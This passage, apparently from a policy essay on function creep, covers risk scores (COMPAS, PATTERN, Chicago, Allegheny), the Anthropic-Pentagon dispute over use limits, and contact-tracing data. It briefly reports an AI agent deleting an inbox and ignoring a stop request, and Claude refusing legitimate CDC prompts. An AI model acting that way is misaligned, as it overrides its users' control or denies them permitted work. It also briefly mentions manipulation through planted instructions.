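Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that using it for them risked overestimating the danger a person posed. He added that the judge did not know how the program compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record but not how the company turned them into a score.

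Wisconsin's supreme court unanimously upheld the sentence in July 2016. Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley accepted that the risk tools came from corrections and that using one to set the length or severity of a sentence was "a poor fit". Judges could still consider the scores when diverting low-risk people from prison, deciding whether someone could be safely supervised in the community, and setting the terms of that supervision. They could not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to punish them, and could not make the scores the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They also had to give reasons for the sentence that were independent of the scores.

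The court required every presentence report containing COMPAS scores to carry these limits and five cautions:

- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
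- Its developers intended it for corrections decisions and not for sentencing.

The third caution refers partly to an analysis published two months earlier by the news organization ProPublica. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed this. The fourth caution also matters in practice, because California's 2010 study of its own prisoners found that the score for general reoffending met the usual standard of accuracy, an AUC of 0.70, but the score for violence did not.

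The court's reasoning is weakest where it applies the limits to Loomis. The court concluded that the trial judge had given the scores "little or no weight" because the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without them. But a judge defending a sentence is not neutral about what influenced it, and this judge had originally cited the risk tools as a reason for refusing probation.

In terms of who decided, the case is closer to an authorized extension than to unnoticed creep. A court with the power to stop the new use examined it in public and allowed it with conditions, although judges had already started using the scores this way. Accounts of the ruling could easily leave out the conditions. The vendor titled its announcement *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*, but quoted the words about "limitations and cautions" below the title.

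### Off-label sentencing

Collins argues that any use of these scores in sentencing is off-label. She objects to using them for a decision they were not built for, whereas some critics concentrate on accuracy or bias. Her clearest evidence comes from the tools' makers. The manual for the LSI-R, a widely used competitor of COMPAS, states that it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty", and one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had wanted to keep it away from the courts.

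In a prison or probation office, a high score should lead to more treatment, but in court the judge may treat the same score as a reason for prison, perhaps for a longer term. Both responses aim to reduce crime, treatment by changing the person and prison by keeping them away from the public. The factors behind the score are also harder to defend in court. Staff can use the fact that someone left school early to choose a course for them, but a judge who adds months to a sentence because of it is punishing a disadvantage. Criminal history can count twice, because the judge reads the record and the score already includes it. Most tools leave out the crime that brought the person to court, because it is a weak predictor of rearrest.

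Collins also rejects the Wisconsin court's distinction. A judge who decides that someone is too risky for supervision in the community will usually send that person to prison, which almost everyone considers the more severe sentence. A rule that permits the first decision but forbids the second is therefore very hard to follow. She seems right, and Loomis's own sentencing is the best illustration.

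Supporters answer that judges have always predicted who will offend again, and that without a score they guess. The American Law Institute, whose Model Penal Code influences state legislation, endorsed risk tools at sentencing in 2017 partly for this reason. Its commentary cites research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than professional judgment. The law professor Christopher Slobogin argued that the tools at least do not explicitly focus on race or poverty, as a judge's "seat-of-the-pants" assessment might. But COMPAS may be only modestly better than guessing. Collins points to a 2018 study in which the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found it no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

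The reply is a good one where the law requires a judge to consider future risk and the judge would otherwise rely on a hunch. It is strongest for low scores, which can give a nervous judge a reason to keep someone out of prison. But a better estimate of rearrest does not show what a longer sentence would achieve. Validating a score for decisions about sentence length would require evidence on how similar people fared after different sentences, such as the two columns missing from the example above.

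Virginia offers some evidence because, as Collins notes, it built a tool specifically for sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first circulated in 2019, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the state's judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, although they often departed from the recommendations. The economists detected no overall fall in imprisonment or reoffending. This is evidence against the promise of fewer prisoners and less crime, but it does not support Collins's fear that such scores will increase imprisonment.

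### Do the warnings work?

The Wisconsin court hoped its cautions would help judges decide how much weight to give a score. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *State v. Loomis*, predicted they would not. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" does not learn how serious those questions are or how much to discount the score. The comment also predicted anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees even when it is unreliable.

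*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether warnings about the limits of machine predictions affect people's decisions. In the study, 878 Americans with jury experience saw fifty real cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants who read the warnings changed their risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Wording the warnings more plainly made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

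One combination, strong graphical warnings with feedback and a reward for being right, did make participants follow the machine less, but they then departed from its advice more often when the advice was closer to the truth. The participants were not judges and were deciding on bail rather than a sentence, so the experiment cannot show how the Wisconsin rule works in practice. Its results are consistent with the case of Loomis, whose judge had a warning in the file, and with the Detroit face match that led to an arrest despite the caution printed on the examiner's report.

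### PATTERN and the pandemic

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress told the attorney general to create a system, which became PATTERN, to classify every federal prisoner as a minimum, low, medium or high risk for reoffending. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists the system's uses, which include assigning people to programmes, reassessing them as they progress, rewarding participation and deciding when they are ready to move to custody outside prison before their release. Researchers developed the score on the records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015, according to *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton, 2022).

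On 26 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread through prisons, Attorney General William Barr ordered the Bureau of Prisons to let more prisoners serve their sentences at home. The Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) required officials to weigh each prisoner's age, health, conduct, crime and plans for release. It also denied priority to anyone with a PATTERN score above minimum.

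A week later a coalition of civil rights groups objected that this "was not its intended use". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020) pointed out that a forecast of rearrest gives no information about who is likely to die of an infection. In the developers' sample, 7 per cent of Black men were scored as minimum risk, compared with 30 per cent of white men. Someone with an 89 per cent chance of avoiding rearrest for three years could fail to qualify.

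The objection is only partly right. Readiness for custody outside prison was on Congress's list, and federal law already directed the Bureau to favour lower-risk prisoners for home confinement. The likelihood of a new crime is also relevant to sending someone home. But the consequences of refusal had changed. The developers had set the boundary between "minimum" and "low" for ordinary prison management, in which a refusal means waiting longer for release. In the spring of 2020 a refusal could mean catching a deadly disease in a crowded dormitory, so a sensible boundary would probably have let more people out.

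ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* describes an unpublished draft policy, obtained by ProPublica, in which the Bureau of Prisons lowered the highest violence score a man could have and still count as a minimum risk from 21 to 6. Blayne Davis, who was serving a sentence for fraud and had completed over 30 classes, scored seven. That was well within the minimum category in the table published in 2019, but one point over the new limit. Brandon Garrett, a Duke University law professor who had commented on the original version, said, "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument." The Bureau said that it had always planned to update its interim version after hearing comments. But the law required it to publish the method, and its public update in January 2020 had not mentioned the stricter boundaries.

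By 21 May the Bureau had moved about 3,050 people, or 1.8 per cent of those under its supervision. A federal judge accused officials at one Ohio prison of "thumbing their noses" at Barr's directive and ordered them to consider low-risk prisoners too, but an appeals court set the order aside in June. Transfers had reached 21,067 by 29 January 2021, according to the Bureau of Prisons' *DOJ Records Released in Response to Request for Communications*, but that count probably includes people who would have gone home near the end of their sentences anyway.

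Barr announced the new use openly and had authority over home confinement, so the extension was authorized, though its threshold was questionable. The quiet change to the boundaries is more troubling, because a prisoner could not have discovered it from the published rules. The yearly accuracy checks that Congress required would not have caught the problem, because a score can pass them every year and still have a cut-off that makes no sense for the decision it is used for. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, for example, tested predictions of reoffending over one, two and three years.

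### Chicago's list of likely victims and shooters

Officials openly gave PATTERN a new task, but the Chicago police never clearly settled what their own score was originally for. In 2013 the department tried out its Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated risk of involvement in gun violence, based partly on their arrests alongside people who had been shot or killed. The first version had 426 names. Police presented it as a way to reach people before they shot someone or were shot. An officer might visit someone on the list with a community worker, offer help finding a job or leaving a gang, and warn of heavy penalties for any further crime.

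The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, evaluated that pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). The study compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or murder, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers found that officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and suggested that some had used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

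Another possible explanation is that the people on the list did commit more shootings, in ways the comparison missed. The department also objected that RAND had studied an early version of the list, which the department had since improved. But better predictions alone would not have led officers to offer more help. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that, according to the department, 117 of 140 people arrested in a drug and gang raid were on the list, a figure that measures the list's usefulness for arrests.

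The list also grew, and a version that the city published in 2017 scored 398,684 people, far too many for home visits. The department stopped using it in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticized its unreliable scores, poor training, weak controls on access to the information, and use of arrests that had never led to a conviction. Like the welfare systems that Dedyaev studied, the program mixed help and policing from the beginning, so the arrests did not clearly break a rule. It is still a good example of function creep, because the list's use moved from prevention towards investigation without any public decision.

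### Allegheny County's limit

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tried to prevent its child-welfare risk score from being used for decisions it was not built for. Since August 2016, its child-welfare staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone telephones to report possible neglect. The tool searches county records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the county will place a child in foster care within two years. A call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. The county's rules limit the score to this decision. Investigators are not supposed to see it, and the county does not offer it to courts as evidence for removing a child.

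This rule has a sound statistical basis as well as an ethical one. The tool predicts what the county's own staff and the courts will do. If an investigator saw a score of 20 and became more willing to recommend foster care, the score would help cause the outcome it predicted, and developers would later count that outcome as evidence of the tool's accuracy.

The score does not fully match even the decision it is permitted for. Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed the county's screeners, who were mainly concerned with whether a child was safe now, while the score estimated what might happen over two years. The county also investigates families with the highest scores unless a supervisor overrides that default, so an investigator sent out on a mild-sounding complaint could guess that the family had scored high.

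It is hard to establish whether anyone has seriously tried to get the score used later in a case. Family courts sit in private, and the Associated Press reported in 2022 that parents and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores. If a judge asked for a score, or an investigator saw one on a colleague's screen, it might never become public. The rule may well have held for a decade, but without a documented attempt to break it, there is little evidence of how strong it is. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the Justice Department was scrutinizing the tool, but for possible discrimination against disabled parents rather than for use at another stage.

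When the county wanted predictions for another purpose, it built a separate model. In 2020 it launched Hello Baby, a voluntary support programme for families with newborns, and used the new model to find those who might need the most help. It announced the programme publicly, let parents opt out of the scoring, and promised not to use the results in child-protection investigations. Building a new model for a new decision addresses the problem of validity better than reusing the old score, but families must rely on the same agency that investigates them to keep that promise.

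Allegheny County's investigators are supposed to work without a risk score, but that rule does not apply in other counties. In 2021, Los Angeles County began piloting a model, developed by some of the same researchers as Allegheny's, that flagged complex cases for supervisors after an investigation had opened.

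## General-purpose AI models: use limits set by contract

A criminal risk score predicts one outcome, and Allegheny County built a second model when it wanted predictions for a second decision. A large language model has no single task. An army office that uses one to summarize supply reports can also give it intercepted messages without changing the software. Developers train these models to handle almost any text, so a buyer cannot tell from the design where the approved scope ends, and somebody has to set the limits separately.

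### Where the limits are

Contracts and usage policies list what a customer may do. A developer can also train a model to refuse some requests, or add filters that block them. Whoever installs the model decides its permissions, such as which files it can read and whether it can send messages or run programs. Different people can change these limits. A developer can quickly rewrite its public usage policy, while changing a contract normally requires both parties to agree. An administrator can widen a model's permissions without telling the developer.

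Technical blocks are harder to ignore than contract terms, but they can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

Military users had Claude Gov, a version of Claude with fewer blocks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a monitor that records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and whose scores Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the military used the model.

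### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with a much narrower kind of software. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set it up in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its first task was to label objects such as vehicles in video from the campaign against Islamic State. Google supplied some of the technology, which it said flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract.

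Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and began combining video with satellite images and other data on a shared map that staff use to select and track targets. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped identify targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, which hit more than 85 targets. People checked what the software found. Moore also said that a separate tool that recommended weapons and the order of attack often did worse than people.

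For the Pentagon this was mostly an authorized extension. In his memorandum, Work called the drone video a first task, so the department had planned from the start to do more, and Congress kept funding the work. The narrower scope, "non-offensive uses only", came from Google's description of its own part and no longer constrained anyone once Google left.

### Policies that the companies rewrote

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The version that replaced it still forbade using the company's services to develop or use weapons, but no longer ruled out military work in general. OpenAI described the rewrite as making the policy clearer. The Intercept reported the removal of the general military ban. OpenAI said it wanted to permit national security projects, such as cybersecurity work with a Pentagon research agency. In December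 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Google responded to the Maven protest by publishing principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted those prohibitions in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

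Both companies had full authority over their own policies and changed them deliberately, so neither change was function creep. But users and employees who had relied on the old wording had no say in the changes. A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it wants, and by 2024 both had good commercial and patriotic reasons to do so.

Anthropic loosened its terms as well. By January 2026 its policy for military partners allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

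### From a contract term to a blacklist

The Pentagon accepted those two exclusions when it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. It had also given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two exclusions.

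On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services. He argued in the memorandum that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security and designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as an essential supplier and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

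Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

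The military did not stop using Claude straight away. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report from late March that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case.

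On 27 August, Lin issued her full ruling, which struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

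Her ruling protected Anthropic from being punished for refusing to drop its two exclusions, but did not give the company a right to them. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose whichever AI supplier it liked, and could therefore have ended the contract over the disputed terms.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation, passed in 2018, is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic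 for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she took it to mean something deceptive, which did not describe a supplier that was open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

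On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

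### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Elected officials and military commanders, not software companies, answer for military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael gave an example from a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials there that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions, which a commander under missile attack would hardly have time to do.

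Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. He took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The appeals court majority nonetheless took seriously the possibility of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

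The evidence that Anthropic could suddenly shut down a model the military is using is weak. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. An installed model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Both points are true, but they apply equally to every other developer, including those that accept "all lawful uses". Thayer's point about dependence is stronger. If a model is built into many military systems, a dispute over its terms can be very disruptive even when nobody can switch it off.

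Amodei defended his refusal partly on grounds of reliability. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough given the possible consequences of a mistake. Makers of other systems set limits for the same reason, as when Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to certain highways. Paul Scharre, a weapons policy expert, supports the technical claim in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He writes that language models sometimes invent facts or tell users what they want to hear, and that an enemy can manipulate them by planting instructions or false data in their input. Scharre also wants the military to adopt AI faster, but he blames the delays on bureaucracy and slow purchasing, and considers it a fallacy to blame ethics policies.

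A model's unreliability is a good reason to refuse a use, but it would no longer apply once a model became reliable enough. It also explains the exclusion of autonomous weapons better than the exclusion of mass surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his main argument was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Naarttijärvi made the same point about Swedish telephone records. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but a company is no better placed than anyone else to decide whether the law should change. Anthropic did not need special expertise to decline to sell its model for mass surveillance, though, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

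The reliability argument can also hurt the company that makes it. At the appeals court hearing in May, Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the designation. If unpredictability alone were enough, it would justify excluding every language model.

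### What OpenAI accepted, and who can check

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes and negotiated safeguards, some of which it described publicly. The full contract is unpublished, so the comparison below depends partly on OpenAI's description and on Rosen's account of what was reported.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement of 2026 |
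|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses that Anthropic's policy allowed | All lawful purposes |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Reportedly restricted |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | The model may not direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Mass surveillance of foreigners | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| The company's view of military use | No direct view | Model runs only in the cloud; OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the Pentagon |

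The two agreements look similar on surveillance of Americans and on weapons, but Anthropic's weapons exclusion applied whatever the Pentagon's own rules allowed, while OpenAI's depends on when those rules require human control. Rosen points out that the main rule, Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy, not a statute. OpenAI has said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later change would not widen the permitted uses. Outsiders cannot confirm this without the full text.

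Other suppliers have less room to negotiate, since Hegseth's order applies to all the department's AI contracts. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic kept its exclusions when they were tested. But with several capable models for sale, one company's refusal limits the military's use of that company's model and may have little effect on the military's actions overall.

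OpenAI is probably better placed than Anthropic was to notice a breach. A company that runs its model in the cloud can keep its own filters in place, and its engineers on site may see how people use the model. But those engineers could not freely tell the public about a classified misuse, and OpenAI would risk losing a large customer if it objected. In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei called the agreement's technical safeguards "safety theater". His company, Anthropic, had just lost the business to OpenAI, and the public evidence is too thin to say whether he was right. Both companies negotiated their limits in private, without oversight from Congress, and Rosen argues that contracts of this kind cannot replace public rules for military AI. An independent inspector with access to usage records could check whether either set of terms was being followed, but neither company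 has announced such an arrangement.

### Agents that exceed their task

An AI agent can also go beyond its assigned task when nobody has tried to widen its use. In his CNAS article, Scharre mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent rapidly deleted her inbox and did not stop when she asked it to. In function creep and in the Pentagon's demand, people choose a new use, and an investigator can ask whether they had the authority. When an agent exceeds its task, nobody has changed the assignment or chosen the extra actions. A contract that restricts what customers may ask for does little to prevent this, but withdrawing a permission, such as the ability to delete messages, limits what the agent can do whatever its instructions.

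## Limits fixed by statute and limits built into the system

A contract term limits an AI model only if people honour it, but a technical restriction can work without their cooperation. Governments faced a similar choice in 2020 when, to trace coronavirus infections, they began recording who had been near whom. Many promised that only health officials would use the records. Police later asked for some of them, and whether they got access depended on how each government had backed its promise.

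A limit can forbid a use, make it impossible, or force a public vote before it begins. A statute can forbid police to use a database, and anyone who wants to allow that use has to ask the legislature openly. But the records still exist, so an official can break the ban and a later majority can repeal it. If nobody holds the records, nobody can obtain them, even with a court order, though a new version of the software might start collecting them.

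### TraceTogether and an overlooked police power

Singapore launched TraceTogether as a phone app in March 2020 and later added a small token. Nearby devices exchanged codes over Bluetooth and stored them for 25 days. Users who tested positive gave their stored codes to the health ministry, which could turn the codes back into phone numbers. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

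In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police could also use TraceTogether data. Tan answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) empowered police to obtain any data, including this data, for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he "had not thought of the CPC" when he gave his assurance (Mothership, 2021). Police had already used the data in a murder investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021).

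In February, parliament passed an urgent law that restricted police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping, rape and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. Officials who misuse the data risk a fine of up to S$20,000 and two years in prison, according to South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. The law also makes protection easier to extend than to withdraw, because a minister can add other contact-tracing systems to the protected list but only parliament can remove one (Malay Mail, 2021).

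The law allowed more uses of the data than Balakrishnan had promised, but fewer than were legal when he made the promise, because at that time police could demand the records for any offence. Parliament openly authorized the extension, but only after police had begun using the data and nearly four in five residents had joined under an assurance that had been wrong from the start. Pritam Singh, the opposition leader, saw no malice in the mistake but found it hard to believe that an efficient government had overlooked its own criminal code.

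In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill Wrap-Up Speech*, Tan defended police access by arguing that time is short in such investigations and that no member would refuse data that could stop an attack. The argument is persuasive for an attack in progress but less so for a murder that has already happened. When the government deleted the data in early 2023, it kept only the records from the one murder case, which suggests that police had rarely used the power.

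### Western Australia: a promise, a refusal and a ban

Western Australia required people to register when they entered pubs, shops and other venues, usually by scanning a code with the SafeWA app. When the app launched, the premier, Mark McGowan, promised on Facebook that only the health department's authorised contact tracers would be able to see the records, according to the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* (2021).

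Police nevertheless obtained check-in records to look for witnesses to the shooting of a senior motorcycle gang member in December 2020, and again after a stabbing in March, according to the Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data*. McGowan learned of this in April and asked them to stop, but the police commissioner, Chris Dawson, declined. McGowan told parliament that Dawson considered it "lawful for police officers to access any information unless it is expressly unlawful", according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

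The government told the public in June and immediately introduced a bill to restrict use of the data to contact tracing. The bill became law that month. The state's auditor general later counted seven police attempts to get the data, three of which succeeded before the ban.

The elected head of the government had asked the police to keep a public promise, without success, because the promise did not change their legal powers. After the ban, Dawson's own reasoning counted against access, since the law now expressly prohibited it. The ban may have made little difference to investigators. The Armidale Express' *WA police accessed contact tracing data* reported that the attorney general, John Quigley, said police had "far more sophisticated methods" of finding out where someone had been, though he was defending his own government's bill.

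### COVIDSafe: criminal penalties from the start

Australia's federal government banned other uses of its contact-tracing data before police could ask for it. Its COVIDSafe app, launched in April 2020, used much the same design as TraceTogether, so a central authority could identify the contacts that an infected user uploaded. An emergency order, followed in May by a statute, made it a crime punishable by up to five years in prison to collect, use or disclose the data for almost anything except contact tracing. The statute overrode other laws, so police could not get the data with an ordinary warrant. It also barred employers and shops from requiring people to use the app.

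No police force is known to have obtained COVIDSafe data for a criminal investigation. In November 2020 the inspector general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies reported that some of these agencies had picked up COVIDSafe data incidentally while lawfully collecting other material. The inspector general found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

The federal ban on police use of COVIDSafe data may never have been seriously tested. Police in Singapore gained access to data from a very similar design, which suggests that the statute made the difference in Australia, but COVIDSafe also held little that a detective would want. By the time the government shut it down in August 2022, it had found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed. Venue check-in records were far more useful to police because they showed where nearly everyone had been, and they had weaker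 protection. In June 2021, police in Queensland used a warrant to get such records while looking for a stolen police gun.

### Contact records that stay on the phone

In May 2020 Apple and Google released a design in which no central authority could work out who had met whom. Health agencies in dozens of countries built apps on it. The system worked in five steps:

1. Each day, the phone generates a random key and stores it.
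2. From that key it computes a new code roughly every ten minutes, up to 144 a day, and broadcasts the current code over Bluetooth. Without the key, nobody can tell that two codes came from the same phone.
3. Phones nearby store the codes they receive for 14 days, with the date and signal strength.
4. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the daily keys from the previous two weeks, after a health agency confirms the result. The codes received from other people stay on the phone.
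5. Every other phone regularly downloads the new keys, recomputes the codes and looks for them in its own records. If it finds enough matches with a strong signal, it warns its owner.

Fourteen keys yield 2,016 codes. If 1,000 people report a positive test on the same day, each phone has to check about two million codes, which is a small job for a modern processor.

| | TraceTogether | Apple and Google's design |
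|---|---|---|
| Who creates the changing codes | The health ministry | The phone |
| What an infected user uploads | Codes received from the people they met | Their own daily keys |
| Who identifies the contacts | The health ministry | Each contact's phone, for its owner |
| What police could demand from the government | An infected user's contacts | Random keys with no contacts attached |

The design had gaps. Police who seized two phones might compare the codes on one with the keys on the other, and someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town could have used an infected person's published keys to work out where that person had been. In 2021 the research company AppCensus found that Android phones were copying the codes into a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google had to fix the flaw.

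Governments also tried to change the design. In April 2020 France asked Apple to relax the iPhone's restrictions on Bluetooth so that a centralized French app would work properly, and Apple refused. A year later, Apple and Google blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have let people who tested positive upload a list of the venues they had visited. The companies did not let apps built on their system collect location data.

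The limit held both times, but in the second case Apple and Google's rules for developers stopped an update that the cryptography would have allowed. The companies could have changed those rules, or the software itself. In June 2021 many Android users in Massachusetts discovered that Google had installed the state's app on their phones without asking. The app did nothing until they switched it on, but the episode showed how easily Google could change a system that millions of people relied on to stay the same.

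The design also meant that health officials could not see where infections were clustering or telephone the contacts. Even so, Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app in England and Wales had prevented about 284,000 infections by the end of 2020 according to one method and 594,000 according to another.

Germany had both kinds of system. Its official Corona-Warn-App used the Apple and Google design, while many restaurants used Luca, a private app that stored encrypted guest lists centrally. Federal law forbade using guest lists for anything except contact tracing. After a man fell and died on leaving a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, the local health office pretended there had been an infection, which let it unlock the Luca records for the police. Officers contacted 21 guests as possible witnesses. Prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis and apologized.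 The legal ban had not kept the guest list from the police. The Corona-Warn-App had no central list that a health office could have unlocked.

### German toll data since 2003

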